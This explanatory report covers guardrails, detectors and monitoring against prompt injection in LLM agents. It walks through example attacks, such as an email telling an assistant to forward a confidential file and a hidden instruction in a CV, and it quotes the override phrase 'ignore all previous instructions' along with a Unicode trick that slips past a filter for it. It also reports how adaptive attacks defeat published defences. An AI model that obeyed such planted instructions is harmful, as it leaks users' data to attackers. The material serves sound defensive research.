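# Guardrails, Policy Enforcement and Monitoring for Applications Built on Language Models

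## What does security middleware do, and why is a model's own resistance not enough?

Security middleware is software that sits between an application's users, its large language model and the tools the model can use. It filters the text passing between them, decides which actions may run and keeps a record of events. Companies install it because a model sometimes follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the text it reads. Developers train their models to resist such instructions, and the training works most of the time. It is far less certain how many of the remaining attacks can be caught by logs and monitors.

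### The parts of an application

An office worker might use an email assistant to go through her inbox, look things up in company documents and send replies. Besides the model, the application contains a store of documents, tools (functions that read mail, search files and send mail) and a harness, the program that passes text to the model and acts on its output.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the traffic in an application built on a language model into eight stages. The user submits a request. The harness looks up which tools are available and sends the model a combined prompt, which may include passages found by searching the document store. The model responds with a plan of tool calls, which are structured requests to run functions. The harness runs them, collects the results and sends the model a new prompt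 built from everything so far. The model then produces a final answer, which the harness delivers to the user. The middle stages can repeat many times, and a model that calls tools in a loop like this to reach a goal is called an agent.

To send an email, a model produces text that names a function and fills in the recipient, subject and body, and the harness sends the email. So there is always a gap between the model's decision and its effect, and much of security middleware depends on it.

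### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* in September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence but followed the instructions in it instead. The phrase had appeared in a tweet that May, but Willison's post spread it.

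In Goodside's examples, the attack was in the text submitted for translation. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) defines direct injection as an attacker entering malicious commands into the prompt. In indirect injection, the attacker hides them in outside material that the model will read later, such as an email, a document or a calendar invitation, and so needs no access to the application. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to approve the CV for interview, and the system may do so.

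For the email assistant, the attack is a message from an outside address. Most of it reads like a routine note about a project, but further down it contains a request for whoever is processing the mail to find a certain confidential file and forward it to the sender. The worker has only asked for a summary of the morning's messages. The assistant opens this one along with the rest, and the attacker's request becomes part of the model's input.

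Attackers already write messages meant to manipulate AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported the year before. The message posed as a colleague's follow-up on restructuring paperwork and asked the assistant to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

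### One stream of text

Web programmers faced a similar flaw in the 1990s. In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a web form, and a careless program pastes it into a query and runs it. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the query with a blank in it and sends the user's text separately, so the database never treats that text as code. In 2022 Willison hoped language models could work the same way, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model of the time already had two such slots, but injection through the data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture of the time.

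David C explains that a language model, unlike a database engine, processes instructions and data in the same way. The model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. A harness can label part of that sequence as untrusted, but the label is only more tokens, and the model must have learned to take it into account.

Current chat models do receive such labels, in the form of role tags that mark each stretch of text as system instructions, user message, tool result or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these tags affect the model's internal processing. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each tag and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag had been applied. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could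 learn only the effect of the tag.

They then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when correctly tagged, 83% without any tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words. The tags barely changed the score, which depended almost entirely on the style of the writing.

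The same pattern holds for planted commands. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the model's internal confusion about the source was lowest to 70% when it was highest. That result alone is only a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also reworded a set of attack texts to remove the imitated style while keeping the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

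Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a defence inside the model can work. The model may ignore an attacker's request in an email because it recognises that the text came from a tool, in which case the wording doesn't matter. Or it may ignore the request because it resembles attacks from training, in which case an unfamiliar wording is more likely to succeed. Ye and colleagues think current models rely mostly on resemblance, which would explain why models with near-perfect scores on fixed tests still fail against attackers who keep trying.

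### Model-level defences

A model-level defence is resistance to injection that the model's developer trains into it. The best-known version is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. It ranks the sources of text, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. OpenAI's current order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, tool.

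Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule down exactly. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranking. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each source of instructions can further narrow what the model may do, unless its demands would leave no options, in which case the model ignores them. In the email assistant example, "summarise my mail" and "forward the file" do not contradict each other, since a model can do both. Taken literally, the rule therefore protects the file only if someone has anticipated the problem and used a higher source to forbid the forwarding or to tell the model never to take orders from email.

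Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to keep to the hierarchy by having an attacking model write conflicting messages, try them on GPT-5-Mini and revise them after each result. A short program graded the responses. Against human attackers who adapted to the model, GPT-5-Mini kept to the hierarchy in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8% before training. Training thus removed about two thirds of the failures, but roughly one attempt in eight still succeeded. It also slightly lowered the model's win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%. GPT-5-Mini is a small model and newer ones resist better, but none is guaranteed to resist every attack.

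Other methods mark the boundary between instructions and data in the prompt, as StruQ does with special tokens. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that this depends on the model following the markers, which is doubtful if it wasn't trained on them. Fine-tuning a model to follow an instruction hierarchy also requires access to its internals. A company that rents its model through an API usually lacks that access, so it has to rely on whatever resistance the model already has.

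OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. It has also conceded, in a blog post that Fortune (2025) quoted, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A small failure rate matters more here than for ordinary software faults, because the attacker chooses the input and can try again. If a model resisted 99% of attempts and the attempts were independent, a hundred emails would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than one who repeats the same attack.

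David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. The email assistant has the worker's access to confidential files, which the outside sender lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that nobody can fully fix this one. He says designers should limit what it can do when it fails, and that an application that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

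### The four jobs of middleware

Input filtering checks text before the model receives it. A detector, a classifier that scores text for signs of injection, can read each email as the mail tool returns it. Google runs such classifiers in front of its Gemini assistant. The system drops any retrieved material in which they find malicious instructions and answers from the rest, or blocks the response if all of the material is bad. OpenAI writes that input filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because spotting one is much like spotting a lie without knowing the context.

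Output filtering checks what the model has written. Google's assistant removes suspicious links from its answers and blocks images from outside addresses. The image rule guards against data theft, because an image's web address can contain stolen data, and loading the image sends that data to the outside server.

The third job is enforcing policy on actions. A policy engine applies written rules to a proposed tool call, then allows it, denies it or asks a person. Gemini asks the user to confirm before it deletes calendar events. ChatGPT's Safe Url mechanism looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to a third party. If it finds any, it either shows the user that information and asks for consent, or blocks the transmission. Both checks apply because the action is risky, so neither has to establish that an email was malicious.

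Logging with monitoring means keeping a trace of each run and having a program or a person read it for signs of attack. A trace is the ordered record of the run's inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every use of a tool. He adds that attackers usually need several tries to get an attack right, so failed tool calls may reveal them early. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that companies should treat successful attacks as a normal operating condition and prepare to respond to them, as security teams already do for laptops and servers. Theirs is a position paper and does not measure how well monitoring works.

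In the case of the confidential file, the four jobs have quite different material to work with.

| Job | What it receives of the attack | Can it stop the forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | The text of the outside email, before the model reads it | Yes, if it recognises the request |
| Output filtering | The model's written answer, perhaps an innocent summary | Only if it also checks outgoing mail |
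| Policy enforcement | A proposed call to send a confidential file to an outside address | Yes, if a rule covers the case |
| Logging with monitoring | The whole sequence: email read, file fetched, message sent | Only if the monitor acts before the sending |

The last column depends on whether a check sits at an enforcement point, a place in the system where it can stop an action before the action takes effect. Input filters, output filters and policy engines normally sit at one, and such blocking checks are usually called guardrails. A monitor that reads finished traces can alert a security team only after the file has gone, though the team can still cut off the assistant's access, warn the worker and search other inboxes for the same message. Such a monitor has more time and context than a blocking check, which must return a decision while the user waits, often from a single email or tool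 call, and which interrupts legitimate work whenever it wrongly blocks an action. Some monitors run during the task and can halt it, which gives them part of both advantages.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) stress in *guardscope* that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. This limits all of these checks, because agents can act by means other than the tool calls a company has chosen to check.

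### Detection rate, false-positive rate and precision

Three figures measure how well a filter or monitor distinguishes attacks from ordinary traffic. The example below uses invented counts for a detector that scans 10,010 emails.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails with an injection | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless emails | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| All emails | 109 | 9,901 | 10,010 |

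The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 9 of 10 (90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 100 of 10,000 (1%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, here 9 of 109 (about 8%). A person reviewing the alerts would therefore open about eleven harmless emails for every real attack.

A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate has low precision only when attacks are rare. On a test set with 10,000 injected emails and 10,000 harmless ones, the same detector would flag 9,000 attacks and 100 harmless messages, so its precision would be about 99%.

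## How do input filters recognise an injection, and how often do they succeed?

A typical input filter cleans up the text, searches it for known attack phrases, scores it with a small classifier, and compares the score with a threshold. Published success rates range from under 1% to 100%, and the same detector's rate can vary across most of that range depending on the test.

### From text to verdict

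Normalising text, or cleaning it up, matters because pattern rules compare it character by character. Red Hat's tutorial *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026), for a toolkit the company helps to develop, starts with a rule that blocks any prompt containing "ignore all previous instructions". Changing "ignore" to "Ignóre" got past it. The chatbot filter in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* therefore converts unusual Unicode characters to plain ones, collapses extra spaces and decodes Base64 and URL-encoded passages before it compares anything.

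The patterns are usually regular expressions, each matching a family of phrases. Red Hat next tried 35 of them, covering orders to ignore earlier rules, requests for the system prompt, role-play and similar tricks. The patterns blocked three blunt attacks but missed four subtler ones, including a simple question about what instructions the model had received earlier. They also blocked four harmless questions, including one from a user trying to enter recovery mode on a laptop and another from a user who wanted to turn off a webcam filter.

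Some filters look for statistically odd text instead. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a string, and is very high for the near-gibberish that automated attack programs append to prompts. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, in the same toolkit's documentation, describes a perplexity rule that caught 49 of 50 such strings and flagged 0.04% of harmless prompts. However, NVIDIA set the rule's threshold using those same 50 strings. A second rule, which divides a text's length by its perplexity, looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety rules. It caught 31% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of harmless prompts. Neither rule seems likely to stop the email assistant's attacker, who writes in ordinary business English.

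A classifier accepts only a limited amount of text at once, often 512 tokens, which is a few hundred words. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors as their documentation prescribes. Most of them cut the text off at the limit, so they miss any instruction further down. Meta's Prompt Guard models split the text into segments, and a detector called Sheltron uses overlapping windows, which makes it less likely that a boundary cuts an instruction in two. Both score each piece and use the highest score for the whole text. This way the whole text is checked, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

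The classifier is a small language model trained on labelled attacks and harmless texts to give each text x a score s(x) between 0 and 1. The filter flags x if s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold, commonly 0.5. Raising t reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

Developers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. AUC can be a poor guide to how a detector performs at the strict thresholds a live system needs. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested two generations of Prompt Guard on Meta's private set of English jailbreaks. The older model had an AUC of 0.987 and the newer one 0.98, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the older model caught 21.2% of the attacks and the newer one 97.5%.

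Depending on its confidence in a pattern match, the filter in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* can pass the text on with a warning for later checks, replace the suspicious part with a placeholder, or reject the whole input. In an agent, the usual choice is between dropping the flagged tool output and stopping the task to ask a person. Dropping the output is quicker, but if the flag was wrong, the agent continues without information it needed.

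The filter may also return no result. NVIDIA warns that its jailbreak check fails open, so requests go through when the detector is unreachable, times out or returns an error. The toolkit logs the failure but sends no error to the application, so a company that doesn't monitor the detector's availability could lose the protection without noticing.

### Small classifiers and LLM judges

Pattern matching adds almost no delay. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, it took a median of 2.1 milliseconds, and the small classifier that ran after it took 18.4, on a data-centre GPU. At the chosen threshold, the classifier caught 72.2% of attacks and flagged 5.1% of harmless queries. The two sizes of Meta's newer Prompt Guard take 19 and 92 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on similar hardware.

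Larger guard models need not be much slower. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) timed a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard at about 20 milliseconds and an eight-billion-parameter version at 63, though a model of the same size from another family took 243. A judge that writes out its reasoning before it answers is slower than these models, which produce a short verdict. In an example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, two judge calls took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds. At that speed, a judge would add 17 to 30 seconds over twenty tool calls, while the larger Prompt Guard would add about two.

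A filter can use the extra time to consider context. "Find the file and forward it" is a normal request from the office worker but suspicious in an outsider's email. A classifier that receives only the sentence cannot tell the two apart. Meta's first Prompt Guard tried to detect any attempt to change an agent's goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about the user's intent. Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore narrowed its successor to explicit jailbreak techniques, none of which the email assistant's attacker uses.

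An LLM judge can receive the user's request along with the suspect text. Liu built two from general models with seven and eight billion parameters, asking each whether a tool output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The judge's score comes from the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers:

s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

It therefore has a threshold like any classifier. Simpler judges don't use the context. The self-check in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* gives a model the user's message and asks whether the message would make a language model break its moderation policies. If the answer is "yes", the user gets a stock refusal. NVIDIA cautions that the result depends strongly on how well the chosen model follows the prompt.

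A judge is also a language model reading untrusted text, so an attacker can try to inject it. Chennabasappa and colleagues reduce this risk for their judge by showing it only the agent's reasoning and actions, not tool outputs. An input judge can't take that precaution because it has to read the untrusted text to assess it.

A larger model is not always a better filter, either. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to detect injections in a financial search tool at JPMorgan Chase, using 500 harmless queries from the tool's logs and 500 synthetic attacks. The model classified 95% of 581 real user queries correctly, compared with 78% for a prompted GPT-5.2. Since 467 of the queries were harmless, a filter that never flagged anything would have scored 80%.

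Together with the accuracy figures, the macro F1 scores, which give attacks and harmless queries equal weight (0.92 for the trained model and 0.73 for GPT-5.2), imply that GPT-5.2 caught around nine in ten attacks but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless queries. The trained model wrongly flagged at most about 7%. Part of the gap between the models may be due to the bank's broad definition of an injection, which can include asking a banking chatbot to write code. Training on the application's own rules clearly helped here. However, the test covered only what users typed, and the harder problem for agents is text that someone else has planted.

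### How toolkits combine the checks

Few companies write all of this themselves. NVIDIA introduced one of the best-known toolkits in *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) as a proxy between the user and the model. It has its own small language, Colang, for describing how a conversation may go. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the current version can check the user's input, retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, tool calls and their results, and the model's output. A developer lists the checks for each of these in a configuration file. Any check can be a regular expression, a classifier or a judge, so Red Hat could replace its patterns with a classifier by changing a few lines.

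*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* tested NeMo Guardrails on three chatbots, using the toolkit's default injection settings. The toolkit cut the success rate of attacks from 71.4% to 35.1% and blocked 8.4% of harmless queries. The paper's own system cut the success rate to 11.3% and blocked 4.8% of harmless queries, but it also checks outputs and labels the source of each text, and its designers ran the comparison.

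LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in its own products, runs a fast classifier before a slower judge. The classifier, a newer version of Prompt Guard, scans user messages and tool outputs. The judge, AlignmentCheck, then compares each of the agent's actions with what the user asked for. A separate component inspects code that the model writes. If a travel agent opens a review page with a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside site, Prompt Guard can drop the page. If Prompt Guard misses the instruction, AlignmentCheck may detect that the agent has stopped planning a trip. Because AlignmentCheck is a monitor that reads traces, this report covers its strengths and weaknesses later.

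Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the combination on recorded runs of ten models from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The benchmark includes places where an attacker can plant text.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

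This test counts a catch only when the agent had obeyed the attacker, whereas most detector tests also count attacks the model would have ignored. The classifier therefore stopped 57% of the attacks that the models had failed to resist, and the two checks together stopped 90%. The runs all used one attack template, which presents itself as an important message, and came from models that are now two or more generations old. Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied attacks.

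### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

*Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, published by Mozilla.ai in November 2025, tested ten open models on emails and tables from BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts attack instructions into everyday documents. It concluded that a detector called PIGuard was effective, catching 96% of the email attacks. But the harmless examples came from a different dataset, of prompts for chat models, so a detector could do well partly by telling documents from prompts rather than by recognising attacks.

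Liu asked in October 2026 whether such scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent, where it mostly receives tool outputs such as database records, lists and confirmations that an action succeeded. Liu needed a set of these outputs known to be harmless and a matching set known to contain attacks.

AgentDojo includes, for every task, the sequence of tool calls that solves it. Liu ran those calls directly, without a language model, on data containing no planted attacks, and recorded 339 outputs that were harmless by construction. Liu then planted an attack at every available point and repeated the calls. Each output counted as injected if it differed from the clean output of the same call, and otherwise as harmless. With three attack templates, this produced 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs.

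Liu first tried a seemingly easier method, searching each output for the attack text. AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines when it formats a tool's output, so one of the attacks never appeared word for word, and the search labelled every output containing it as harmless.

τ-bench provided a second source. It simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and replaying its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. It has no built-in place for an attacker to write, so Liu chose product names, which a seller on a real marketplace controls. The attack instructions came from InjecAgent, a benchmark by another research group, and yielded 584 injected outputs. Liu also ran the detectors on BIPIA's emails, tables and coding answers, this time with clean versions of the same documents as the harmless examples.

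All three tests measure detection at a 1% false-positive rate. For each detector, Liu set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts, then counted the attacks that scored above it. A low rate matters because an agent handles far more harmless outputs than injected ones, and every false alarm can make the user's task fail. The AgentDojo tasks average 3.5 outputs each, so even a 1% rate would cause a false alarm in roughly 3.5% of harmless tasks if the errors were independent.

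One of the banking tasks asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns only "Password updated." PIGuard scores this output at 1.00, the maximum to two decimals. If the system drops flagged outputs, the agent gets no confirmation that the password was changed. If the system stops to ask a person, the user has to intervene although nothing was wrong. Liu counts the task as blocked in both cases.

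The same output helps to explain why PIGuard does so badly at a 1% false-positive rate. On the larger AgentDojo set, with the usual threshold of 0.5, PIGuard catches 73.1% of injected outputs but flags 20% of harmless ones. To reduce false positives to 1%, the threshold has to rise above scores like that of the password message. Almost every attack also scores below that higher threshold, so PIGuard catches only 2.1% of them.

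The table gives results for seven of the fifteen detectors and for both judges. Blocked tasks are harmless tasks in which the detector flags at least one output at its default threshold. Detection is measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector or judge | Blocked tasks, AgentDojo | Blocked tasks, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
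| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | not reported | 9.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
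| Llama judge | not reported | 9.6% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

Red Hat replaced its regular expressions with the ProtectAI v2 classifier, which judged 12 of 13 chat prompts correctly. In Liu's tests, the classifier flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. But it flags 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. Since a task needs several outputs, more than two thirds of the tasks would fail or need a person to step in, which a trial on chat prompts or emails would not have shown.

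Filters ranked similarly by false-positive rate on the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, but their detection rankings were less consistent. Liu compared rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, it was 0.67 for false-positive rates and 0.28 for detection. Between AgentDojo and BIPIA, it was 0.01 for detection, and PIGuard ranked first of fifteen on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had some of the steadier results, yet it caught 97.5% of the jailbreaks in Meta's own test and detected only 69.4% and 57.9% on tool outputs at the same false-positive rate.

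The judges did reasonably well on the agent benchmarks but stayed below the best dedicated detectors. Memorisation can't explain the Llama judge's score on AgentDojo, because the model's training data ends six months before the benchmark came out. However, both judges are small models from 2024, and Liu did not test a frontier model as a judge. Liu also did not vary the judges' question, which was about actions the user did not request.

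That wording probably matters. BIPIA sorts its attacks by goal, and the Qwen judge caught 69% of one group of code attacks but only 1% of the attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's own question, for instance by reversing the text. Most detectors did worst on requests for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector 39%, and the others at most 20%. Missing them may do little harm, since the attacker gains little. The email assistant's attacker wants it to take an action, so AgentDojo's attacks, which all aim at actions, are the closer match.

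Adding context did not help every kind of detector. Sheltron can accept the user's request as an extra input, although its documentation does not describe this use. When the request was included, Sheltron's detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and the share of harmless τ-bench outputs it flagged rose from 4.4% to 69.7%, presumably because the model had never learned to use that input.

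### Does the training data explain the results?

Liu argues that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, whether or not the particular attacks appeared in training. Form here means the kind of text around the attack, such as a short chat prompt, an email or a database record. To check this, Liu searched the public training data of two detectors for text from the benchmarks.

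PIGuard's training set contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which include 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. The 95.1% figure comes only from attacks in the test half, none of which appear in the training set. This is a fair test by the usual standards of machine learning, but both halves come from the same source and place attacks in the same kinds of document. The score therefore shows how PIGuard performs on more BIPIA data and is little evidence of how it performs on other data.

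The InjecAgent attacks allow a more direct test of whether PIGuard is better at catching attack text it was trained on. Its training set contains 53 of the 62 attacks, but only as short prompts and never inside a tool output. When the attacks appeared in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 and 55.8% of the outputs containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few to draw conclusions from the small difference, but a large benefit from having trained on the text would probably have shown.

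By contrast, Horizon-Labs was trained on attacks that plant instructions in documents and tool responses, and it led both agent benchmarks. Liu searched the five public sources of agent-style attacks in its training set and found nothing from AgentDojo, InjecAgent or BIPIA.

The form of the training data does not explain every detector's results. Sheltron's documentation also reports training on agent inputs, yet it caught only a fifth of AgentDojo's attacks. Prompt Guard 2 reports no such training and caught more than half of the attacks on both agent benchmarks, with almost no false alarms. Chennabasappa and colleagues attribute this to a change in the training objective that discourages overconfident scores on unfamiliar harmless text. Another possible reason is that AgentDojo's templates are blunt orders addressed to the model, much like the jailbreaks that Prompt Guard 2 targets. Liu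 gives the same reason for Prismor's success on AgentDojo and its failure elsewhere.

The search could find only exact copies, so it would have missed paraphrases, and too little is published about the other thirteen detectors to search them. The form of the training data seems to explain much of the results, and it is hard to think of a better explanation for PIGuard's result on BIPIA. It is one of several causes of the overall ranking.

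Changing the form of the input has a related effect. AgentDojo's records consist of labelled fields, and when Liu removed the labels and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold dropped from 20% to 6.7% with detection almost unchanged. Removing the labels is therefore worthwhile for anyone already using PIGuard on such records. At the strict threshold, however, it raised the detection rate only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

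These detection rates are probably higher than a company would get in practice. The attacks are fixed texts from public benchmarks, and an attacker who adapts to a particular detector would get more attacks through. Liu also set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure the false-positive rate, whereas a company has to choose a threshold in advance, and results can be very sensitive to that choice. For the Llama judge, a handful of harmless outputs with high scores largely determine where the 1% threshold falls, and the uncertainty range around its 55.3% detection rate on AgentDojo runs from 27% to 75%.

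The tool outputs are also simulated, and real web pages and database responses are messier. False alarms, however, do not depend on the attacker, and any company can measure them by running a detector over a few hundred of its own agent's outputs. Even the stronger detectors miss roughly a fifth or more of AgentDojo attacks. According to its model card, Sheltron's score is a signal for policy and approval systems, and permissions still need to be enforced where the agent acts.

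### Commercial platforms

Liu could test only detectors with downloadable weights. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* is one of the few side-by-side comparisons of the filters built into commercial cloud services. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own AI security products and so has an interest in finding gaps in those filters. Unit 42 tested three anonymised platforms with the same underlying model and every safety filter on at its strictest setting. It ran the tests before 10 March 2025, and the services may have changed a good deal since.

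| Platform | Jailbreak prompts blocked (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

Platform 2 matched Platform 3's detection with about a twentieth of the false alarms, so strictness alone doesn't explain the difference. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review ordinary code. Most of the attacks that got past the filters used role-play, in which the user asks the model to answer as a character. The report's counts for Platform 1, 65 prompts blocked and 51 missed, leave seven of the 123 unexplained.

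The test prompts are requests typed by a user who wants forbidden content, and a service that blocks 91% of them might do much better or much worse on an instruction hidden in a calendar entry. The test gives some idea of how much the filters add to the model's own training. With the input filters off, the model refused 109 of the 123 prompts. With them on, Unit 42 found that 51 prompts got past Platform 1's filter, and the model produced harmful content for five of those. On the other two platforms, none of the prompts that the filters missed led to a harmful answer.

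## How much do outside safeguards add when the attacker adapts?

Liu's fifteen detectors were tested on attacks that were already public, and nobody reworded them after seeing which ones a detector flagged, as real attackers can. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, have broken most of the published filters that researchers have tried them on. Filters can still stop many individual attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 has the closest measurement of what outside safeguards add. In coding tasks, they stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. They made no difference in tasks where the model operates a computer's screen, but very few of those attacks succeeded anyway.

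### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Tests usually report the average success rate of a fixed set of attacks. The best attack that anyone could write succeeds at least as often as the best one in the set, and so at least as often as that average. The share of attacks that a defence blocks in the test is therefore an upper bound on its protection against an attacker who looks for the best attack. Careless attackers may succeed less often than the attacks in the test set.

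The bound can change quickly. In July 2026, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of beating Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). By September, Anthropic was reporting results on nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the figure had risen to 4.8%. A change in how Gray Swan ran the test may account for part of the rise.

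### Twelve defences under attack

In an adaptive test, the attacker writes candidate injections, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the most promising injections to write the next batch. Either a person or a language model can write them. The tester decides how many rounds to allow and whether the attacker sees only the system's final behaviour or also the detector's score.

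Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran such loops against twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken at all. The benchmarks differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Where it acts | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
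|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Wording of the model's prompt | Above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Training of the model | 96% to 100% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Outside detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Outside detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Outside detector with a secret test phrase | Above 80% |
| MELON | Outside check that runs the model twice | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

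Against the four ordinary detectors, an attack succeeded only if it got past the detector and made the model obey. The search program received the detector's confidence score and verdict after every attempt, which is more information than most real attackers get. Human attackers needed less help and still produced hundreds of successes across the detectors. Many successful injections read like routine workplace instructions, so a detector could catch them only by flagging many more harmless texts. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but in Liu's tests it also flagged a fifth of harmless tool outputs, and this strictness may explain much of its resistance.

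MELON detects injections by comparing two runs of the agent rather than by judging the wording. The first run is normal, and the second replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an instruction in the data. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that stays inactive during the second run. Even without information about how MELON works, the search found some injections that worked only in the first run.

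Stacking several detectors did not solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### How developers and competitions test models

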